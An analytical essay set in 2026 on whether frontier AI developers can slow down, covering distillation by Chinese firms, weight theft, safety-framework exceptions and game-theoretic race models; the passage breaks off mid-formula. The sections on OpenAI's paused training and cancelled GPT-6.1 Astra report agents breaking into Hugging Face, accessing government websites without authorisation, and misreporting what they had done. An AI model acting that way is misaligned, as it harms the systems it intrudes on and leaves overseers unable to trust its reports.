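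On 8 September, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They said the Chinese government probably knew, and called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development.

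The agencies based that conclusion on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Those are good evidence that the companies wanted the data, but they don't show how much worse the Chinese models would have been without it. The agencies also list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September, many months after the first R1. DeepSeek kept updating its models in 2025, which could explain why newer American models are on the list, but not the dates the agencies give.

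The agencies also wrote that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Fable 5 appeared on 9 June and K3 on 16 July. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argued that this left too little time for Fable 5 to affect K3 much, since a developer still has to do a lot of filtering and reinforcement learning after the first round of examples. Both could be right if Moonshot collected the data but used it mainly for a later model.

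On 9 September, China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as a common practice and threatened countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It added that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* notes that, in an earlier statement about K3, the ministry had denied that Chinese companies distilled American models, while arguing that the practice was widespread in both countries. Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* reports that the six companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

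Distillation is common, as the ministry says. But while developers that publish their weights usually permit people to build on them, OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to train competing models.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

In November Reuters published a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company records and government documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). There is little doubt that Chinese researchers distil American models, because they describe doing so in these documents. In one 2024 project, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a second OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen. The team also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.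 In the documents reviewed, the Chinese government encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for industry, but doesn't tell companies to distil American models.

Reuters' sources disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position is closer to the official's, but it also campaigns for tighter chip controls, and its case for them is stronger if Chinese progress depends on American models. Lambert, who doubts that distillation is crucial, builds open models and so has an interest in defending them.

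The people close to the Chinese developers are probably nearer the truth. DeepSeek's work on R1 showed that rewards alone could teach a base model to reason. DeepSeek later acknowledged that the web pages in the base model's training data included answers from OpenAI's models, which may have helped, but most of the improvement still came from the rewards. Distillation may explain more of MiniMax's progress, since MiniMax put so much effort into it and targeted skills in which Claude was well ahead, such as agentic coding.

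If American companies managed to cut off access, Chinese developers could instead pay experts at home to write examples, which would be slower and more expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback, worst for independent developers and milder for companies with plenty of their own data, like ByteDance and Xiaomi.

A slowdown would weaken distillation in another way. If the teacher stops improving, the student gets closer to it and has less to learn from each new batch of answers. A student can occasionally overtake its teacher, as one of Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models did when it outperformed the larger Opus model of its day, but that requires good training of its own. A leader could also keep its strongest model in-house during a slowdown. Followers would then have none of that model's answers to copy, but the leader would lose the revenue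 from it.

### Working it out again

Rivals can learn from a product that a training method works, even if they copy none of its answers. Suppose it costs $10 million to try a new method properly, and researchers give it a one-in-ten chance of working. Companies would spend an average of $100 million for each success, and many wouldn't start. Once a competitor's product shows that the method works, a good team's chance might rise to one in two, which would cut the average cost to $20 million. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after Roger Bannister did it first.

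A small academic team rebuilt a good part of Google DeepMind's advance in predicting the shapes of proteins from an outline. In late 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 did this far better than any earlier program. The team knew the general layout of the network but not the exact architecture or the training method. Within seven months it had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold used about half as much training compute as AlphaFold 2.

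The same thing may have happened even faster after o1. Epoch AI's writer had heard that Anthropic reproduced the basic idea of a reasoning model about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. This is hearsay. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic then needed about a year to get the full benefit of the idea.

Rivals also reach similar answers without any hint, because they have similar problems. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, and argued that existing knowledge had made many of them almost inevitable. Frontier developers share even more than those inventors did. Their chips are fast at the same operations and run short of memory in the same places, and their customers want the same things, mainly good code and long documents at a low price. Anyone who tries to process a million-token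 text on such chips will eventually look for a way to compress what the model stores about it.

Outsiders can rarely rule out a leak, which weakens this evidence. When two companies adopt the same method within a few months, each may have invented it independently, or somebody may have talked. Still, secrecy does less to block this route than any other, except for methods that improve a company's internal work and never show up in a product. If the leaders slowed down, they would demonstrate fewer new things, and followers would continue their own research but have to take more of the $10 million gambles themselves.

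### People who change jobs

An engineer who leaves for a competitor takes along much of what the old employer knows about building models, including what didn't work, which companies rarely publish. Frontier developers also find it hard to keep people. California, home to OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their rivals, doesn't enforce contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor.

Companies have therefore turned to trade-secret lawsuits, partly because AI technology has few other legal protections, according to Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard*. In the best-known case, Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, accused OpenAI of poaching employees and encouraging them to steal confidential information, including source code. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026, finding that xAI had pointed to eight people who left for OpenAI at about the same time but to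 no misconduct by OpenAI itself (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026)). She dismissed it again in June, without letting xAI amend it, and held that asking new hires to talk about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

A company has to show that its rival received and used its secrets, and downloaded files alone aren't enough, the litigator Sarah Tishler explained in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler quoted in Ars Technica article about xAI v OpenAI lawsuit*. The law can punish someone who takes source code, but it offers much less against someone who remembers that a certain experiment failed. Apple and OpenAI are also suing each other, though over devices rather than models, and OpenAI says 400 Apple employees have joined it (The Straits Times'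 *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets* (2026)).

These cases show that many people change companies, but they don't show how much know-how those people take with them. Higher pay draws talent towards the leading American companies rather than Chinese ones. Epoch AI puts a junior researcher's salary at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions also stay there. Job moves therefore probably do more to keep the American companies close to one another in capability than to help China.

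One AI safety researcher has tried to estimate how much insiders know that outsiders don't. The researcher judged that seeing a frontier company's private information now would be about as useful as seeing everything that the public and the rumour mill will know about AI in two and a half months. This was close to the median guess of the company employees who had considered the question.

The estimate rests on comparing what insiders and outsiders know in three areas. Insiders have the largest advantage in knowing how companies train models to behave safely. They also see new capabilities first, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after finishing them. The researcher thought secrets about architecture and algorithms mattered least, partly because open models are close behind.

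The researcher's careful guess of two and a half months covers information that helps make AI safe. A competitor trying to build a model would value data filters and training tasks that are of little use to a safety researcher. The researcher also hears a lot from friends inside the companies, so someone without such contacts would be further behind. And reading a company's notes is no substitute for running experiments on its chips. Still, the estimate suggests that staff at the leading companies don't have years of undisclosed progress, at least for now. The researcher expects the gap to grow if AI speeds up research and companies release less of what they have.

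For a while, a slowdown might cause more know-how to leave with researchers. People who joined a company to build the most capable models may not want to wait, and a rival outside the agreement could offer them a job. They would bring the unpublished methods they know, though those leaving each year would have fewer new ones to bring.

### Stolen ideas and stolen weights

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over about a year starting in May 2022, he copied thousands of pages of confidential documents while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The documents described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. A company trying to catch up needs this kind of infrastructure knowledge to train large models, though Ding did not take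 a model itself. The trial did not establish that the theft helped anyone build a frontier model.

Model weights have leaked too. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about two weeks somebody had posted them online. There is less public evidence about theft by states, perhaps because successful thieves keep quiet and companies are embarrassed to disclose it.

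Security specialists consider weights easier to defend than know-how. In 2024 researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, described 38 ways to attack a company's weights and defined five levels of protection. Their recommendations included keeping the weights on a small number of well-guarded systems and giving fewer people access. A company at the highest level should withstand the most capable states, and the researchers thought no company could get there without help from national-security agencies. In an early-2025 interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei likewise called it "quite challenging" to keep states from stealing the strongest models for two years, but possible with the government's counterintelligence and with AI models helping to defend the network.

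Weights are easier to guard than ideas, partly because they are larger. K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes. If a company limited its outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than two weeks to copy them, and someone might notice. The main idea behind a new training method fits on a page, and dozens of people may have to know it to do their jobs. A company can split up that knowledge so that few people see the whole, but this slows its own research.

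The two kinds of theft also help in different ways. Amodei thought that a thief could run a stolen model without much difficulty but would find it much harder to develop the next one from it, because the original company had built the model for its own computers. Stolen weights would still make an excellent teacher for distillation, because whoever holds them can read all of the teacher's probabilities, which a paying customer can't, and can keep distilling after the leader has closed every account. A single theft during a slowdown could therefore bring a follower to the leader's present level almost at once, but the follower would need chips, tasks and engineers to get much further.

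## What companies have done when slowing down would cost them ground

A company that slows down alone gives its rivals time to catch up by any of these routes. The largest frontier developers have planned for this by writing exceptions into their safety rules for when a competitor is less careful.

### Exceptions for careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit exception. It covers three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these needs strong safeguards before release. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that kind of ability. It must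 first rigorously confirm what the rival did, and then meet three conditions:

- The change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- OpenAI's safeguards stay more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to support this claim.

One reasonable argument for the clause is that once a dangerous ability is freely available, strict safeguards on a second model with the same ability prevent less harm. The third condition also means that OpenAI can weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival but must keep them stronger than the rival's. If every developer had the same clause, none could be the first to weaken its safeguards. But some developers don't have it, and if a rival publishes its model's weights with hardly any safeguards, OpenAI could be "more protective" with only slightly stronger ones.

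The clause does not mention speed, but it covers Critical systems, so OpenAI could presumably use it to lower the standard it must meet before ending a halt. The company's leaders make the final decision, and a board committee oversees them. OpenAI has since published a separate framework for Californian and European law, in which it writes that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

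Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would stop building its models if it believed their capabilities had outstripped its ability to control them, as Sarah Myers West describes in AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*. Anthropic dropped this promise to pause alone in February 2026. Kaplan told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone while competitors blazed ahead. The revised policy commits Anthropic to a delay only if it considers itself the leader and thinks the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic has arguably met the first condition since November, but it also decides for itself whether the second is met.

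Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, includes a similar reservation. It says that some protections have much less value unless the whole field applies them, and that whether Google adopts them may depend on what other developers do.

The companies also decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. OpenAI faced a similar question after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that several outside experts believed the episode may have reached the Critical level. OpenAI did not confirm this,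 but it deactivated and encrypted the research prototype involved. Altman said the breach had also forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. These steps are roughly what OpenAI's rule for Critical models requires.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) says he takes AI companies' written safety rules "seriously" but no longer "literally". He expects a company to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and to hold back an obviously risky model even if it has technically crossed no threshold. If he is right, companies' actions are a better guide to their future decisions than their written rules.

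### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this a rare case of a major developer giving up a release for safety reasons. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and more prone to act without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

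The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, shortly after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by accessing government websites without authorisation. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra was easier for OpenAI than the headlines suggested, because it had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, only a week before the decision (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since its defects would have annoyed customers. A company that uses an AI agent to repair its software needs to know which repairs the agent actually made.

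OpenAI probably did lose some ground because of the decision. By late October its best public model, still GPT-6 Astra, trailed two rivals on the Artificial Analysis index: Claude Opus 5.5 and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone would soon be able to download. GPT-6.1 Astra might have prevented this, though nobody outside OpenAI can compare its scores. Within weeks, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and roughly drew level with Anthropic's new leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, on Epoch AI's index.

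### Models that Anthropic kept to itself

Anthropic has held back models for longer. In April it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because the model could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades. Anthropic could have sold the model widely, so the restriction probably cost it revenue. Export controls forced the summer suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that suspension is not evidence of whether Anthropic is willing to slow down.

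Anthropic's August risk report disclosed two more unreleased models. thezvi describes Model 1 as broadly similar to the Mythos models, and Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and reserved for use inside the company. On Anthropic's own capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. It stood out on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers:

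| Model | Score on the research test |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |

Mowshowitz offers several guesses about why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal. The company may have built it for specialised internal work, thought it too dangerous to release, or worried that releasing it would speed up other developers. The last guess would fit with Anthropic's redaction of METR's report on its research, for which the company gave a similar reason.

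Whatever its reason, a company can keep a model internal without slowing down. If Anthropic's researchers use Model 2 to build its successor, they benefit from its strongest skill while rivals can't train on its answers. Anthropic gives up some sales but may increase its lead. From outside, this can look like caution even when the company is working as fast as before. It would count as slowing down only if Anthropic also limited how its researchers used the model, as it now does for the first 14 days with a significantly more capable one.

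### Did the pace fall after September?

The release dates show no obvious slowdown after Amodei's call on 12 September:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches Kimi K3 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra |
| 12 September | Amodei calls for a joint slowdown |
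| Week of 21 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna, and pauses its most advanced training |
| 28 September | OpenAI drops GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 23 October | Moonshot offers Kimi K3.1 Pro to customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 |
| By 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |

Capability scores also kept rising. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above GPT-6 Astra. That gain came in about two months. At the trend rate of 14 points a year, it would have been a little over two points.

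But the index is too imprecise to measure a change of pace over such a short time. Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for models from 2024 and early 2025 are roughly 5 to 13 points wide. If every company had halved its pace on 12 September, from 14 points a year to 7, the best model three months later would have scored only 1.75 points lower. Nobody could reliably detect that difference. Even after a year, the gap would be only seven points.

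Models also take months to make. Developers had probably started work on most of the autumn's releases before anyone called for a slowdown, and a decision in September to train less may not affect what customers can buy until the following year. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run, for example, was due to begin in November, so the delay could hardly have affected Fable 5.2.

METR had much better data for its study of Anthropic, but it examined a different question. Its main result was that Anthropic's scores on its capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic made as much progress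 on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR also found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or chips, holding the company back.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

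The study is good evidence that Anthropic had sped up by the time its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. It can't show whether the company slowed down afterwards, because METR's work ended on 29 October and fewer than seven weeks of the year it examined came after Amodei's essay. A doubling is fast, but it is well short of the pace at which OpenAI's rules would require a halt. By one of OpenAI's definitions, self-improvement becomes Critical when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several consecutive months.

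The division of computing power would be a more direct sign of restraint, because a company that moved chips from training to safety work would be slowing down before its products showed it. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the study, before METR had reached a conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed reporting the division publicly, and writes that it would expect its figures to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. This suggests that Anthropic has not yet changed its pace very much.

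### What a delay costs

Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, according to Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. At those rates even a short delay could be expensive. If a delay of d weeks pushed a company's whole growth curve back by that much, and revenue grew g-fold a year, revenue on any later date would fall by a share of

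1 − g^(−d/52)

If Anthropic's revenue is growing tenfold a year, a six-week delay would cost it 23% of revenue. OpenAI would lose 13% if its revenue is growing 3.5-fold. These are upper limits, because existing models keep selling and a company can improve its products without a new pretraining run. But lost revenue also leaves less money for chips, which slows later research, so a company that falls behind may find it hard to recover.

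Developers also pay for computing power during a delay. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, six weeks of compute and infrastructure cost about $4.6 billion. A delay doesn't waste all of that, since the same chips can serve customers, run reinforcement learning or test ideas for the next model. Postponing a training run while the chips do other useful work is much cheaper than shutting them down, but it also slows development much less.

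A company that slows down could lose customers, because many businesses reach models through similar software interfaces and can switch suppliers without much work. They have more reason to switch when a rival charges half the price. But they don't all switch to the strongest model, and Mowshowitz mentions relatively low adoption of Fable 5. A company that is slightly behind for a month may keep most of its customers.

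Stock-market investors add another kind of pressure. When METR published its findings on 5 November, Anthropic was planning to go public that month. Chan and Huamani wrote that the offering could be the largest ever. A company about to go public needs to convince buyers that its growth will continue. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the American stock market was tied to hopes for AI, so a general slowdown could also hurt many people who own no shares in either company. Yet Anthropic's shares rose when it announced its six-week delay. Investors may have thought the delay too short to matter, or valued the lower risk of an accident.

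### Cheap restraint or real restraint?

A cynic could explain most of this record by saying that companies hold back when they have little to lose. OpenAI gave up a defective model when it had three new ones on sale. Anthropic kept a strong model for its own researchers, and it postponed a training run just after taking the top score on Epoch AI's index. Each company continued to release better models within weeks of asking for a slowdown. If the cynic is right, we can learn almost nothing from their conduct about what they would do if a rival were about to take a decisive lead.

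OpenAI's pauses in training are harder to explain this way. A company that cared only about winning could have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers, fixed the monitoring and carried on training its successor. OpenAI instead interrupted its most advanced training in September, having already paused training after the July break-in, even though Anthropic and Google were close enough to overtake it. The pauses may also have protected OpenAI itself, since its agents had attacked other companies and could do so again. But a simple picture of a race leaves out this kind of self-interest, in which a company slows down because an accident could harm it more than a late release would.

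The delays were short, and most followed a specific failure. OpenAI had caught its agents misbehaving and needed time to fix the problem. Amodei asks for something harder, which is to hold back capable models that pass the existing tests when society or safety research is not ready for them. Anthropic has come closest so far by restricting Mythos Preview, which it did alone rather than under an agreement.

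The postponed pretraining run will be a harder test. Anthropic decided to delay it while level with OpenAI or slightly ahead. If OpenAI or Google releases a clearly better model before the run starts, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping to the delay and trying to catch up.

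## What formal models of the race predict

If a rival overtook Anthropic before January, the case for Anthropic keeping to its delay would depend on how the rival reacts to restraint and on how much danger a faster race adds. Economists have built simplified models of such choices. The models show what would have to be true for restraint to make sense, but they can't forecast what a company will do.

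### A dilemma or a problem of trust

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives an example with two countries that works just as well for two AI developers. Each side can race or hold back. Survival is worth 1 to each side, and control of the technology is worth another 4. If only one side races, it gets all the control; otherwise they share it equally. Racing reduces a side's payoff by 0.8, and holding back reduces it by 0.2. A catastrophe, which has a 10% chance even if both hold back, destroys the value of both survival and control. If both hold back, each side's expected payoff is therefore 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5.

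The first column of figures below is Gan's example. The other two apply the same formula to higher risks.

| | Gan's example | High risk | Very high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk if one side races | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Risk if both race | 40% | 50% | 80% |
| Payoff if both hold back | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payoff from racing alone | 3.2 | 1.7 | 0.2 |
| Payoff if both race | 1.0 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| Payoff from holding back alone | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

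Gan's example is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (3.2 against 2.5) or races (1.0 against 0.6). So both race and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

At a risk of 50%, a company does best by holding back if it trusts its rival to do the same, but it does better by racing if it expects the rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Neither company would want to abandon mutual restraint, but they have to trust each other to reach it. At 80%, holding back is best whatever the rival does. If one racer is as dangerous as two, the dilemma becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 34%, and at 70% holding back becomes the best choice whatever the rival does.

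An agreement to slow down needs penalties if the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but good information about rivals may be enough if it is a stag hunt. Executives' public statements don't show which game they think they are in. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei saying in January that they would favour a pause if every competitor joined, but players in both games prefer joint restraint to a joint race. To tell the games apart, one would have to know whether the executives would cheat even if they were sure that nobody else would, as players in a prisoner's dilemma would.

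Researchers disagree about whether AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that it is one when racing is the better choice whatever the others do and everyone would still prefer joint restraint. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, dispute the first condition. They think that people overestimate the rewards of racing and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

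*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that even the prospect of an enormous disaster deters nobody. In its model, the possible catastrophe is the same for every player, so it cancels out when a player decides whether to wait. This reasoning holds if a rival is certain to deploy the technology anyway, but not if waiting lowers the risk, as it does when a rival is willing to wait too.

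### When knowing about rivals adds to the danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model that later work often builds on. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e measures the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than reducing safety does.

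Armstrong and his co-authors compared three situations. If no team knows any capability, even its own, the risk of disaster for small μ is

1 − μ / (en)

If every team knows every capability, it rises to

1 − μ / (e(n + 1))

Their formulas, which also cover larger μ and teams that know only their own capability, give these risks for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
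|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1), skill matters a lot (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5), skill matters little (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this model, a team that doesn't know where it or its rivals stand has little reason to cut safety, because the cut probably won't decide the race. A leader that can see a rival close behind has more reason to, because even a small cut might be decisive. The race is always safest when teams have no information. If they do have information, making it public can be safer than keeping it private when teams are less hostile and skill matters little.

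This result complicates the case for making companies disclose more. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't respond if a rival shows restraint. Real developers can change course within weeks. More recent models allow for this, and in them information about rivals often helps.

### Three companies and one prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies on the last stretch towards very powerful AI. It begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to spend on capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research and the rest serves customers. Faster research means an earlier finish, but it leaves less time for safety research to reduce the danger. Each company tries to maximise

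e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

H is the total danger from all three companies, so e^(−H) is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe. T is the number of months the company takes to finish, and r is the rate at which it discounts the future, set at 0.25% a month. B is the value of still being in business, Π is the prize for commercial leadership (three times B), and p is the company's chance of winning that prize. Each month of head start improves a company's odds against a rival by about 8%. A company a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other would have a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three were level.

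If the three companies decided together, they would accept another month of delay whenever it lowered H by at least 0.0025, enough to make up for their impatience. A company that decides alone needs a reduction of about 0.083, which is 33 times as much:

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 ≈ 0.083

The factor of 3 appears because a company that slows down alone removes only its own third of the danger but takes the full loss from finishing late. The 0.075 is what it loses by giving rivals a better chance at the prize.

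| | Compute spent on capability research | Months to finish | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Common rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The first row is mostly assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and then chose the pull of the prize so that racing companies would spend exactly half their compute on research. The 69 months is the model's own result. It follows from

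2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50% / x) × (2^(18/12) − 1)

where x is the share of compute that goes to research. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed, and compute doubles every six months whatever the companies decide. With x at 0.06%, T is 69.

Limiting research to 0.06% of compute is close to banning it. The companies finish only because their compute grows about 2,900-fold in 69 months, so 0.06% of it at the end is more than a company's entire compute at the start. Companies that had almost stopped capability research might well buy fewer chips, and they would then take even longer to finish under the same rule.

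### What one company, or the Accord, can achieve

If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, the other two slow down from 50% to 35%, partly because they have one fewer rival. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, only 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, because each would gain by speeding up again.

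Still, a company that believed it could lower the risk of catastrophe by 18 percentage points on its own would have a strong reason to do so. This gives some support to Häggström's argument that Anthropic should wait longer whatever its rivals do. But the 18-point figure holds only if each company contributes a third of the danger. If the danger comes mainly from the most advanced model, restraint by one company achieves little while another has an equally advanced model.

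Gan also applies the model to September's White House Accord and finds that the Accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much as before from going faster.

The audits could still make the race safer. If they led every company to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%, even though the companies would respond by putting all their remaining compute into research. But the Accord does not require any company to devote more compute to safety. Under a common rule on speed, the same increase would reduce the risk to 4%.

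### Why complete openness would slow everyone down

In the model, companies can also reach the coordinated pace without any limit on speed if they all publish their capability findings immediately. No company can then get ahead, because its rivals can use each discovery as soon as it can, so moving faster no longer helps it win the prize.

If only the prize were removed, companies would still use 0.33% of their compute for research, more than five times the coordinated share, because each would count only its own third of the danger. Openness also corrects this. When findings are shared, one company's research moves all three forward, so if it slows down, all three finish slightly later with slightly safer models. Its effects on timing and danger are each a third of what the whole industry could achieve, so it faces the same trade-off as the industry and makes the same choice.

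Plan A relies on a similar effect, but real releases usually leave out the data and training tasks. A delay before publication also restores part of the competition. On Gan's numbers, a company that kept its findings private for three months would improve its odds against each rival by about a quarter. A company could also publish most of its work but keep back its best idea, so someone would have to check that nothing was withheld. Published findings also reach foreign developers, which this model leaves out.

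### A follower that learns from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* adds a foreign follower, whose speed is

own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term is diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month. Gan sets δ at 10.6%. If the leader stopped and the follower did no research of its own, the gap after t months would be

G(t) = G(0) × e^(−0.106t)

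The gap between the leader and the follower would halve about every 6.5 months (ln 2 / 0.106). It would never close completely, because a follower that only copies has less left to copy as it catches up.

The follower's own research has to close the rest. At a constant research speed, catching up takes

ln(1 + u) / δ

months, where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. In Gan's main case the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, so u is about 4.4 and the formula gives 16 months. In the full model its research speeds up along the way, and it catches up in 12.

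These 12 months are an input too. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and worked out how much diffusion would have to contribute to produce both. The 81% is therefore a consequence of somebody's judgement, and nobody has measured it. It is probably too high for a developer like Moonshot, whose K3 mostly combined well-known ideas with good engineering. If diffusion contributes less, the follower catches up sooner, because its own research doesn't fade as the gap closes:

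| Follower six months behind | Catch-up time if the leader stops now | After 12 months of joint pause | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% of progress from diffusion | 12.0 months | 8.6 | 5.7 |
| 41% from diffusion | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| No diffusion, keeps pace by itself | 6.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| No diffusion, as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |

The last two columns cover a follower that joins a pause and later breaks it in secret. It catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted, although neither side has improved its models in the meantime, because both have kept adding chips. For the follower with equal compute, the catch-up time T after d months of pause is given by

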